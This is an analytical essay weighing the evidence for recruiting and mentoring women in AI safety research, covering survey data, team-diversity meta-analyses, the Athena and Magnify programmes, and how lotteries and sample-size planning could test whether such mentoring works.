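### Do women see alignment differently?

AE Studio suggested an explicit effort to recruit well-qualified women for a different reason. It inferred from its survey that the field may be missing perspectives on basic questions. Female alignment researchers were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence, more likely to want the field to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering.

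About a dozen women answered the survey. With 12 women and 113 men, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for an opinion survey. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about 60% of the time. The sample is far too small to reliably detect differences that AE Studio calls slight.

AE Studio also compared the respondents on many measures, including personality traits, moral values and opinions about alignment. If men and women gave the same answers on average to 20 unrelated questions, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one difference significant at the 5% level, and an 8% chance of three or more. Two of the three differences are closely related, since anyone who wants a more multidisciplinary field will probably think an engineering background is less necessary. AE Studio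 described the project as exploratory and asked others to replicate it. Its write-up gives test statistics for several other comparisons but not for the one between men and women, though the raw data are public.

Research area alone could explain the differences in opinion between men and women. Suppose 30% of interpretability researchers and 60% of other alignment researchers favour coexistence, whatever their sex. If 60% of the men but only 30% of the women work on interpretability, 42% of men and 51% of women will favour coexistence overall. In that case, if women took interpretability places that would otherwise have gone to men, opinion in the field would stay the same. Recruiting more people of either sex into other areas would shift it towards coexistence.

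Some commenters on Athena accepted a version of this. One suggested that any intellectual benefit might come from women's tendency to specialise in biology and psychology rather than computer science. Another agreed but said Athena should then favour applicants from those subjects. Short's announcement did welcome interdisciplinary work and people with non-traditional backgrounds.

The views that women favoured are not rare among men. More than 55% of the whole sample wanted a more multidisciplinary field, so even if every woman did, at least 56 men did too. If alignment teams still hire mostly engineers, the reason is unlikely to be a shortage of people who want a more multidisciplinary field.

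The five-year researcher offered a more careful version of the viewpoint argument. She thought life experience made no difference to fundamental topics such as interpretability or decision theory, but helped a great deal in applied work, such as deciding how to train a model on human feedback when the people giving the feedback disagree. One participant made a similar point with an example from an article Short had cited, about researchers who had paid too little attention to how seat belts affect women. Half the people affected by AI will be women, so a mostly male team could overlook something in the same way. The participant was replying to the user who had checked Short's sources. That user had argued that female scientists' better understanding of women matters less for alignment because AI systems are neither male nor female. The argument is a good one about interpretability, but it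 is weak when applied to systems that screen job applicants or give medical advice.

### The studies cited for Athena

*Announcing Athena* also claimed that research "consistently" shows diverse teams to be more innovative. The user who checked its four sources found little support for this. One was the magazine article with the seat-belt example, which describes problems that female scientists helped to correct but doesn't show that knowledge in general grows as more women join a field. Another was a web page that quoted the charity Oxfam on the benefits of women in public office without linking to any research.

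The other two were academic papers. *A Qualitative Investigation of an All-Female Group in a Software Engineering Course* (Cox and Fisher, 2008) studied a single group project with seven participants. According to the user who checked the sources, the group apparently scored higher than groups run by men, but the study had no control group, randomisation, blinding or preregistration (publicly recording the planned analysis before collecting data). A researcher also took part in the project she was studying.

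The user made the same objections to *From marginality to legitimate peripherality* (2007), which Short cited as Kahveci (2008). It studied 74 people in a college programme for women in science, mathematics and engineering. It followed three women in detail over two and a half academic years and added a questionnaire and interviews with other students. It concluded that the programme had great potential to help women become full members of scientific communities. The user pointed out that the only student it described as changing her main subject had moved from biology to exercise physiology, which the user considered a step away from core science.

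These objections are fair if the papers are meant to prove that such programmes work. Small qualitative studies can still show what participants found useful, which may be all an organiser needs to design a programme. But neither paper compares mixed teams with single-sex ones. Short cited them for a separate claim, that all-women programmes benefit women. If the female project group did outperform the others, that would be a point in favour of a team with no gender diversity.

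Short replied that she regretted emphasising the papers, which she had meant as background rather than proof. She didn't see their small samples as evidence that the problems women face are imaginary.

### Better evidence on diverse teams

The most thorough summary of the research is a meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, in which Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports. They registered their main methods in advance. They measured each link between diversity and performance as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and decided beforehand to treat anything under 0.1 as insubstantial.

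The average correlation between demographic diversity, which includes gender, age and ethnicity, and team performance was 0.014 (interval 0.001 to 0.026). Of two teams picked at random, the more diverse one would perform better about 50.4% of the time. The correlation for gender alone was also positive and statistically significant, but very small.

Individual correlations varied widely around this average, with most between about −0.18 and 0.21. Research and development teams benefited more from diversity than other teams, with a correlation of 0.058, but mainly from differences in members' jobs and length of service. Demographic diversity was no more strongly linked to creativity or innovation than to other outcomes.

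Wallrich and colleagues also found signs of missing results. Significant negative findings about demographic diversity appeared only 32% as often as expected (interval 13% to 73%), so the true average may be lower than 0.014. But the correlation rose to 0.025 when they used only objective measures of performance. Nearly half of the studies concerned management teams, so the average is a rough guide to a group studying language models.

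The average may be so small partly because diversity both helps and harms teams. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues expected diversity to bring more information into discussions but also to encourage members to sort each other into "us" and "them". In a meta-analysis of 38,304 teams, they found more of this sorting in more diverse teams.

Studies of scientific papers give more encouraging but inconsistent results. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, examined 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Papers by mixed-gender teams were more novel and more highly cited than papers by all-male or all-female teams, and the advantage grew as teams approached equal numbers of women and men. The advantage held for small and large teams and across 45 subfields.

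*Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) covers natural language processing, a field much closer to AI safety, along with library and information science. Mixed teams gradually came to receive more citations on average than single-sex teams, as in medicine. But citations peaked where one gender made up only 5% to 15% of the authors, which is possible only with at least seven authors, since one in six is already 17%. Large teams tend to attract more citations, so some of the peak may reflect team size if the analysis didn't fully adjust for it.

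A third study, *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), used the contribution statements in more than 130,000 papers, mostly biomedical, to separate the people who led a project from those who supported it. In both groups, citations first rose and then fell as gender diversity increased. In small teams, more gender diversity among the leaders was associated with fewer citations. The most cited combination was an all-female leadership group with an all-male support group.

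Zhao and colleagues also list studies that found no effect, including a study of more than 25,000 teams that wrote management papers. Findings that a middle level is best need extra caution, because a benefit that levels off can look like one that reverses. Only one of the studies that Wallrich and colleagues reviewed for such curves properly tested for a turning point.

None of these studies assigned people to teams at random. Well-funded laboratories may attract both more women and more citations, and even a sample of 6.6 million papers can't rule that out. Citations also partly reflect how many people a paper's authors know. Women also don't always share in a team's benefits. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of nearly 3 million computer science papers, in which working with more colleagues of the other sex was associated with better research performance for men and worse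 performance for women.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of gender diversity on AI safety teams. Evidence from other fields is too weak and inconsistent to justify a team leader choosing colleagues by gender to improve research. Supporters of programmes like Athena would do better to drop the argument that gender diversity improves research, because critics can easily rebut it and the talent argument doesn't depend on it.

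### Fair treatment

The fairness argument doesn't depend on research output. AI safety organisations give out salaries, training and influence, and people of similar ability who want them should have a similar chance of getting them. If a woman loses a mentor because she wouldn't go out with him, that is unfair even if an equally good man takes her place and the research doesn't suffer. Wallrich and colleagues likewise point out that the performance of diverse teams doesn't affect the moral and legal case for equal opportunities.

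However, unequal numbers don't prove unequal treatment. Men and women passed the MATS mentors' bar at nearly the same rate, and a fair process applied to a pool that is 30% women will produce a cohort that is about 30% women. Defenders of the argument can reply that mentorship, introductions and safety at social events affect who applies. This is plausible, but they need to show where similar people are treated differently. The testimony about mentors is initial evidence of this.

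Fairness is a reason to adopt rules that protect everyone, such as consistent selection criteria, open advertising of jobs and a proper way to complain about a mentor. Men without contacts in the field would benefit too. Fairness is a weaker reason to prefer women in selection, since a man who loses a place as a result may have done nothing wrong.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

Another argument for broader participation is that deciding which dangers of AI deserve attention involves value judgements as well as technical ones, so the people who will live with the consequences should be heard.

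*Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Swali, 2023) made a version of this argument for Chatham House, a London policy institute, when Britain hosted governments and AI companies that November. The summit's organisers had divided risks into misuse and loss of control, and their published programme mentioned "global inequalities" but not gender. Swali listed harms that this approach could miss, including recruitment software that recommended fewer women, medical models that missed liver disease more often in women than in men, and deepfakes used to harass women and children. She argued that gender also matters to catastrophic risks, because biological weapons can damage fertility and affect the sexes differently. She criticised the summit for being exclusive, which she saw as an obstacle to wider input.

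Someone focused on human extinction could answer that it would kill women and men alike, and that a short summit can't cover every harm. But a summit focused on extinction could still cover some harms specific to women. For example, a session on biological weapons could include their effects on pregnancy.

A harder objection is that recruiting more women as researchers may not change the research agenda. Men could have adopted Swali's list, and a group of women who all came through the same fellowship might have ignored it. Female researchers aren't elected to speak for other women, and a machine learning graduate in London may have little in common with a clerk whose employer has just bought screening software. Better representation among researchers is therefore a poor substitute for consulting the public.

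The legitimacy argument applies even more strongly to nationality. Only about 7% of EA Survey respondents live in low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live. The argument also applies more to governance than to technical work, because officials who draft safety standards make decisions on behalf of other people, while researchers who study the inside of a model mostly don't. It supports open agendas, public consultation and seats on the bodies that set standards, but gives little reason to change who gets a technical fellowship.

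### Reasons for caution

**Attention and money are limited.** Short argued that nobody has to choose between reducing catastrophic risk and supporting women, because one programme can do both. A programme can have both goals, but its budget could also be spent on other safety work. At the Cape Town fellowship's cost of about $20,500 per person, $200,000 would pay for nearly ten fellows, so a women's programme with that budget would need to achieve at least as much as those fellowships to justify its cost. This objection is weaker for cheap measures such as publishing selection criteria or rewriting a call for applications.

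**Selecting by group may be unlawful.** Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally forbids employers to choose a less qualified candidate because of sex or race. But it lets them favour a member of an underrepresented group when two candidates are equally qualified, and allows proportionate extra help, such as training or targeted outreach, for groups with low participation.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 generally forbids employers from selecting people by sex or race. In 2024 a federal appeals court also blocked a venture fund's grant contest for Black women under an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts. That law covers race but not sex, so programmes for women and programmes for Black researchers can face different legal risks. The rules also depend on whether a fellow counts as an employee, a student or a grant recipient. MATS, with fellows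 in Berkeley and London, would have to comply with US and UK law.

Group-based selection, even where it is legal, can insult the people it is meant to help, as some of the women interviewed for EA organisations reported. Outreach avoids most of this problem because everyone who applies faces the same test.

**The gap may reflect interests.** If most women who understand the work would rather do something else, pushing for equal numbers would waste effort and might pressure people into careers they don't want. Differing interests probably explain some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. Comparing the field with AI research generally, where women hold about 16% of roles, gives one estimate of how much the field itself could change. If alignment matched that figure, 600 technical researchers would include 96 women instead of the 60 implied by AE Studio's survey, a shortfall of 36. Given the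 survey's margin of error, the true shortfall could be from zero to about 60.

These numbers suggest that 50% is an unrealistic target for alignment research in the near future. But they don't show that the other 84% of AI research roles went to men because women weren't interested, and the comparison leaves out governance.

**Norms of debate may suffer.** The critic who quoted the hiring audit believed that weak evidence for diversity programmes goes unchallenged because people fear being called bigoted. If he is right, the habit of going easy on one subject could spread to others and harm a field that depends on open criticism. But outreach, paid application tasks and mentoring don't require anyone to withhold criticism. His criticism also did some good, because it led Short to explain that she had based her programme mainly on interviews with women in the field, which support it better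 than the papers do.

The table sets out what someone with each aim would need to show, and which measures would follow if they could show it.

| Aim | Evidence it needs | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| More capable researchers | Qualified people stay away for reasons other than ability or preference, and reaching them costs less than other ways of finding talent | Outreach, mentoring and removal of deterrents, for whichever groups yield the most good researchers |
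| A wider range of views | Views differ between groups within the same research area, and the missing views improve research | Recruitment from other disciplines, and funding for neglected topics |
| Better team results | Research teams do better because they are mixed, ideally shown by random assignment | None at present |
| Fair treatment | Mentors, reviewers or employers treat similar people differently at an identifiable stage | Consistent criteria, open advertising and independent handling of complaints |
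| Legitimate decisions | People who bear the risks of AI have no say in which risks come first | Public consultation, open agendas and seats on governance bodies |

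## Mentoring programmes for women and how to test them

Most women who could work on AI safety never apply, and some who start may leave sooner than men. Mentoring might help with both, because a mentor can teach a newcomer skills and introduce her to people who hire. At least three programmes have offered mentoring to women interested in AI safety or related work. Their organisers have published what the programmes offered and how much participants liked them, but no estimate of the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between participants' outcomes and what those outcomes would have been without the programme.

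### Athena

For its first round, Athena took applications until 3 December 2023 from women and people of other marginalised genders who had some research or technical industry experience. Applicants answered written questions, then had an interview with the founder, Claire Short, and another AI safety researcher. Some also spoke to a possible mentor. The programme consisted of a week together in Oxford and two months of remote research, with weekly talks and weekly one-hour mentor meetings.

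Short ran the round in early 2024 with 12 mentors, 13 fellows and 2 "retreat fellows". More than 25 people, including visiting speakers, came to Oxford over the week. Athena asked mentors to help fellows refine their questions and methods, and to introduce them to others in the field when that would help their research. Because so much hiring in the field happens through acquaintances, the introductions may matter as much as the research advice.

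The funder Lightspeed gave Short part of the money requested, and Short received another $20,000 through Manifund. The money paid for fellows' travel and for the people running the programme. The Manifund money comes to about $1,300 for each of the 15 participants, but the actual cost was higher because this excludes the Lightspeed grant.

Short hoped to start a second round in January or February 2025, but had no grant for it when she appealed on Manifund. She raised $8,000. In the summer of 2025, *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* advertised a longer version with ten weeks of remote mentoring and a one-week retreat. The deadline was 25 August. Athena's *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women* sets a minimum of 20 hours a week from 14 October to 22 December. It doesn't state the year, but the dates fit the 2025 round. Athena does not seem to have published results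 from that round or announced another.

Results from the first round are also sparse. Short wrote that past participants had gone on to MATS and other research programmes, but not how many. She was preparing a retrospective and offered to share it with potential funders, but there seems to be no public version. When critics questioned the programme in 2023, Short called it an experiment and said one aim was to keep qualified women who might otherwise consider leaving. The first fellows reached the two-year mark in spring 2026, so she could already count how many are still in the field.

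### Mentoring in forecasting, and Magnify

In 2023 Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a joint mentoring programme on AI forecasting. It was open to women, non-binary people and transgender people of all genders who were over 21, whatever their level of experience. The organisers named six mentors, three from each organisation. Mentees worked in pairs on original research, such as estimating how much computing power large AI companies have.

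The programme ran online from 3 July to 1 September and took at least 10 hours a week, including weekly meetings with the mentor and with the whole group. It was free, and anyone accepted could ask for a $1,000 stipend, or about $11 an hour. Participants could join from anywhere, but meetings fell between 4 p.m. and 7 p.m. in Britain, which is 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. in Manila. One commenter called the eligibility rule, which excluded only men who aren't transgender, "pretty vile". Neither organisation appears to have published what the mentees did afterwards.

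Magnify Mentoring is much larger and covers any career that aims to do a lot of good, so only some of its mentees are interested in AI. It began in 2019 as WANBAM, for women, non-binary and transgender people. A mentor and mentee usually meet for 60 to 90 minutes a month for six months. Mentees can also join training and networking sessions and a Slack group.

In two years Magnify arranged mentoring for more than 400 people, according to the EA Forum's *Magnify Mentoring* page. By July 2022 it had received nearly $127,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, or roughly $300 per person, not counting other donors. In 2023 it nearly ran out of money before its next round, for which about 200 people applied. Individual donors gave enough for the round to go ahead, and that November Magnify's organiser, who posts as KMF, announced support from Open Philanthropy (*KMF's Quick takes*, 2023).

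In July 2025 Magnify Mentoring opened a mentoring round to people of all genders from underrepresented groups, particularly people from poorer countries, low-income households and underrepresented ethnic groups. It has kept separate rounds for women, non-binary and transgender people, most recently in March 2026.

Magnify had 203 mentees in 2024–25, and 24 of those who answered a survey had changed their plans (KMF, 2025, *Magnify Mentoring*). Another 10 reported "accelerations", presumably faster progress on plans they already had. The announcement gives neither the number of respondents nor the number of changes that were towards AI safety. If all 203 mentees answered, 12% changed their plans, but if only 60 did, the figure is 40%.

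### Networks and meetups

Women in the field have also set up networks that cost much less than a mentoring programme. Women in Safety and Ethics (WISE) launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It had more than 200 members when it opened its Washington branch. By March 2026 it had branches in Paris, London, Washington, Delhi and Brussels, according to WISE and The AI Collective's *Women in AI Meetup*.

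Most WISE events are informal. The first London meetup was a picnic on Hampstead Heath, where WISE planned to ask members whether they wanted networking, mentoring or just company. The booking page lists 51 attendees for the picnic, compared with 32 for a London meetup in January 2026 and 17 for the Washington launch. Some of those listed may have registered but not attended.

Other groups hold similar events. Women in AI Safety and Alignment's *Women In AI Safety feat. More Light @LISA* lists 37 people at a dinner and talk on AI governance in London. The *Women in AI Ethics and Safety Happy Hour* in San Francisco drew 157 people, and its sponsors included Manifund and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. TSPA advertised a *Women in AI Policy & Safety Happy Hour* in Seattle for June 2026.

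These meetups may partly make up for the socials where there have been few women. But attendance shows only that women wanted to come, and many may already have had jobs in the field. A trial of a single evening would need thousands of people to detect any effect on careers, and would cost far more than the event itself. Organisers could instead record how many newcomers return, and ask a year later whether anyone found a job or a collaborator through the group.

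### High ratings

In the latest round KMF reported, mentees gave Magnify 9.13 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. MATS, which is open to everyone and takes far more of its fellows' time, scored 9.2 on a similar question in winter 2023–24. People who apply for a programme, get in and finish it nearly always like it, so a high rating is weak evidence that it changed their careers.

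Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models, asked Short for evidence that Athena had made a difference, since fellows who went on to MATS might have got in anyway. Short replied that feedback had been positive overall, but she hadn't asked directly about counterfactual value and wasn't sure that asking was the best way to measure it.

The closest question in Athena's survey was whether the programme would offer "distinctive advantages or methods" for entering the field that participants couldn't find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one said other fellowships were good too, and one said "to some extent". The question was worded "will offer", so some fellows may have answered before seeing much of the programme.

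Short was right to doubt that asking fellows directly would settle whether Athena helped them. A fellow who gets a job can't observe what would have happened if Athena had turned her down. She may credit the programme out of gratitude, or credit herself and forget the introduction that led to the interview. Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the programme only by following similar people who did not take part.

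### Trials of mentoring for women in other fields

*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions* (Athey and Palikot, 2026) reports a test of a four-month mentoring programme for women in Poland who wanted to move into technology jobs. The programme had five applicants for every place. Mentors, who were senior women in the industry, chose candidates they would be happy to take, and the researchers then picked at random which of them got places.

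A year later, 46% of the women who had missed out on mentoring had technology jobs. Mentoring raised the figure by 15 percentage points (interval 4 to 26). If the organisers had tracked only the mentees, they would have reported that about 61% found technology jobs, but three-quarters of those women would probably have found one without a mentor.

The trial also suggests that a programme's effect depends partly on whom it admits. Mentors with management experience or longer careers tended to choose women with weaker job prospects, and their mentees gained more. Less experienced mentors preferred applicants who would probably have succeeded anyway. A programme like Athena that picks its strongest applicants may therefore have little effect even if its alumni do well.

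Mentoring helped women in small towns by 26 points and women in Warsaw by 3, although that difference could be chance. If it is real, remote mentoring for AI safety may help most outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A separate online course, in which women built a portfolio of work, cost $15 a person and raised technology employment by 11 points, from 27%, with the largest gains among women early in their careers.

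The longest trial studied junior women economists. From 2004 to 2014 the American Economic Association's committee on women ran two-day workshops called CeMENT, in which groups of four or five women discussed each other's research with one or two senior women. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) compared 202 women who won a place by lottery with 163 who did not.

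By 2018 the workshop had raised the share of women who held tenured or tenure-track jobs by 11 percentage points (interval roughly 0 to 22); the sample average was 74%. The share with tenure at a top-50 economics department worldwide rose by 9 points. But the workshop had no clear effect on whether women had tenure at all, because the share with tenure at unranked institutions fell by 12 points. It seems to have kept women in academic careers and moved some of them to better departments.

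Better connections may explain part of this. Ginther and Na (2021) found in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* that women who attended had three more co-authors before tenure and 1.6 more publications.

The third trial tested whether the mentor's sex matters. Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta (2022), in *Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts*, randomly assigned 150 women starting engineering degrees at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to an older female student mentor, an older male student mentor, or no mentor. Mentors and mentees typically met four times, and neither knew the study was about the mentor's sex.

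| Outcome | Female mentor | Male mentor | No mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in engineering after one year | 100% | 82% | 89% |
| Had an engineering internship | 82% | 65% | 61% |
| Graduated in engineering | 79% | 71% | 66% |
| Graduated in any science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject | 92% | 78% | 81% |

Women with female mentors also kept their confidence in engineering, while confidence fell in the other two groups. The women with female mentors did not get better grades. Wu and colleagues thought the mentoring worked by preserving confidence, but they acknowledge that the sample was small and some results need replication.

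If this carries over to AI safety, an all-female programme with mostly male mentors would lose much of the benefit. Athena asked for established researchers of any sex as mentors, and few of these are women, judging by MATS's mentors. But an older student who has just finished the same course is a different kind of mentor from a senior researcher who can offer a job, and a senior man may be more useful than a male student.

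These trials make it plausible that modest mentoring can affect careers, but all three took place in much larger labour markets. In AI safety, a fellow may get a job that would otherwise have gone to a woman who lost the lottery. Suppose that 7 of the 13 winners and 7 of the 13 losers would have found jobs without the programme, and that one winner then gets a job one of the losers would have had. Eight winners and six losers would have jobs, although the field had gained no women.

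### Finding a comparison group

A lottery is the best way to create a comparison group, and it's fair when a programme has more qualified applicants than places. Organisers would first reject people who aren't ready, as they do now, then group the rest by research area and draw names within each group. Organisers who don't want to leave everything to chance could admit a few outstanding applicants directly and fill the remaining places by lottery. The result would then apply only to the people in the draw.

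Applicants who lose the lottery must be able to reapply, which complicates the analysis. Of the 163 economists who lost the CeMENT lottery, 42 reapplied and 28 eventually attended. Ginther and colleagues kept these women in the losing group, because people who reapply are probably more determined than the rest. They then adjusted for the losers who later attended. If 17% of the losers later attend, a 9-point gap between the original groups implies an effect of about 9 / 0.83, or 11 points, on the women who attended because they won.

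Without a lottery, a programme could compare its fellows with the applicants it only just rejected. MATS has such a group, the 63 applicants for summer 2026 whom mentors would have taken but who got no offer. However, the rejected applicants are, on average, a little less promising. If 60% of the fellows and 45% of the near misses would have stayed in the field anyway, a programme with no effect would seem to raise retention by 15 percentage points. Comparing only the last people admitted with the first people rejected reduces this bias but leaves fewer people to compare.

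A programme that kept no records of rejected applicants could compare its participants with similar people from elsewhere. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* compared women students in a mentoring programme called PROGRESS with other women who matched them on measured characteristics. This method works only if the researchers measured every characteristic that could affect the results. Meeting this condition is a serious problem for AI safety, because the women who apply to Athena may be keener than others with the same degree and job.

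### Choosing the outcome in advance

The engineering trial shows why organisers should decide beforehand what counts as success. After one year, female mentors appeared to have a large effect on who stayed in engineering. By graduation that difference was no longer statistically significant, but there was a significant difference in science and technology degrees overall, because some of the women with female mentors had moved into subjects such as computer science. Either outcome is a reasonable measure of success, but researchers who choose between them after seeing the data are likely to find something to report.

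For a programme like Athena, the main outcome could be whether someone spends at least half her working time on AI safety, including governance, two years after applying. Papers and jobs could be secondary outcomes. MATS already follows up fellows who stay for its extension, and about five months after the programme, 75% of one group had published a paper, a forum post or code. MATS could learn more from that figure if it also counted publications by applicants who narrowly missed a place.

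Much of this information is public, so researchers don't have to rely on surveys. Ginther and colleagues used university websites, CVs and publication records, and traced all but seven of their 365 economists. Athey and Palikot used LinkedIn. The person recording the outcomes shouldn't know who was in the programme, because whether someone works on AI safety will sometimes be a matter of judgement.

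### How many people a test needs

Suppose Athena held a lottery with 13 winners and 13 losers, and the programme raised the share of women still in the field after two years from 50% to 70%. That would be a larger effect than either the Polish or the CeMENT trial found. A typical result would be 9 winners and 7 losers still in the field. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −22 to +52 percentage points, so Athena would learn almost nothing about whether the programme worked.

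Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, would detect the improvement only about 12% of the time, because the winners would usually need a lead of six people, such as 10 against 4. In about one lottery in five, the losers would do at least as well as the winners, and the organisers might conclude that a good programme was useless.

The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is roughly

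$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares. For a rise from 50% to 70%, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives 93 people in each group.

| Share staying rises from 50% to | People needed in each group | Cohorts of 13 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 388 | 30 |
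| 65% | 170 | 14 |
| 70% | 93 | 8 |
| 80% | 39 | 3 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 |

The 65% row is probably the most realistic, since the Polish programme added 15 points. A trial on that assumption would need 340 qualified women in all, but only 77 women met the MATS mentors' standard in four cohorts. A programme of Athena's size would need more than a decade to run a conclusive trial of whether women stay in the field.

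Tracking more of the applicants who missed out would help, because it costs much less than mentoring more people. With three of them for each fellow, a trial would need 63 fellows instead of 93 to test for the rise to 70%. Several programmes could also measure the same outcome and pool their results. Magnify is the only one of the three that might fill a trial in a single round, but its mentees want many different careers, so its trial would have to measure whether participants enter the careers they were aiming for.

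Athena could also measure an outcome that mentoring should change quickly, such as whether a woman applies for a research fellowship or job within a year. Applications matter because most of the imbalance at MATS arises before people apply. If 30% of the losers and 70% of the winners applied for something, 24 people in each group would be enough, or two rounds of Athena. Applying is a weaker measure of success than staying, and the engineering trial showed that an early gap can shrink. It is still worth measuring because it could give an answer after two years, whereas a trial that measured staying might have none after ten.

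Even a programme too small for a trial can publish a table each year showing how many people applied, how many got in, and what the accepted and rejected applicants were doing two years later. One year's table would prove very little, but funders could combine the tables after five or six rounds.

### Stigma, and competition with mixed programmes

Some people worry that a women-only programme marks its participants as needing extra help. An employer might give a women's fellowship less weight on a CV, and some women resent being chosen for their sex. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI safety employers give less weight to programmes like Athena. MATS could test its own reviewers for this bias by having them score the same application with and without the programme's name.

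CeMENT was openly for women and the Polish mentoring served only women, yet participants in both did better than the women who lost the lotteries, so any stigma attached to the programmes didn't cancel their benefits. But women who dislike all-female programmes would not have entered the lotteries, so the trials can't show how many stayed away.

One of Athena's first fellows gave a reason for its format when she said that seeing so many men had made her start to think of the field as a "male thing", and that it was great to see women getting interested. A mixed programme can also let women meet other women if it admits enough of them. The engineering trial did this within an ordinary degree by giving women a female mentor. A mixed fellowship could offer female mentors to women who ask, but it would have to avoid overloading the few it has.

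Another objection is that women's programmes draw women away from mixed ones, where they would meet more of the people who hire. At its present size, Athena can't draw many away. Its 13 fellows equal about 3% of the 430 women who applied to MATS for summer 2026, and women's share of MATS applicants rose while Athena was running. Short presents Athena as a route into programmes like MATS, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, asked Manifund to reopen her 2024 appeal for donations. Allocating Athena places by lottery would test the objection directly, by showing whether the women who missed out joined mixed programmes more often than those who got in.

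Organisers who want to avoid both problems can invite women to speak and open the event to everyone. C2D3's *Women in AI Security Workshop 2026* advertises a day of talks in November at which prominent women in AI security and safety will present their work to researchers of all genders. Men in the audience, including some who will later make hiring decisions, would also get to know more of the women in the field.
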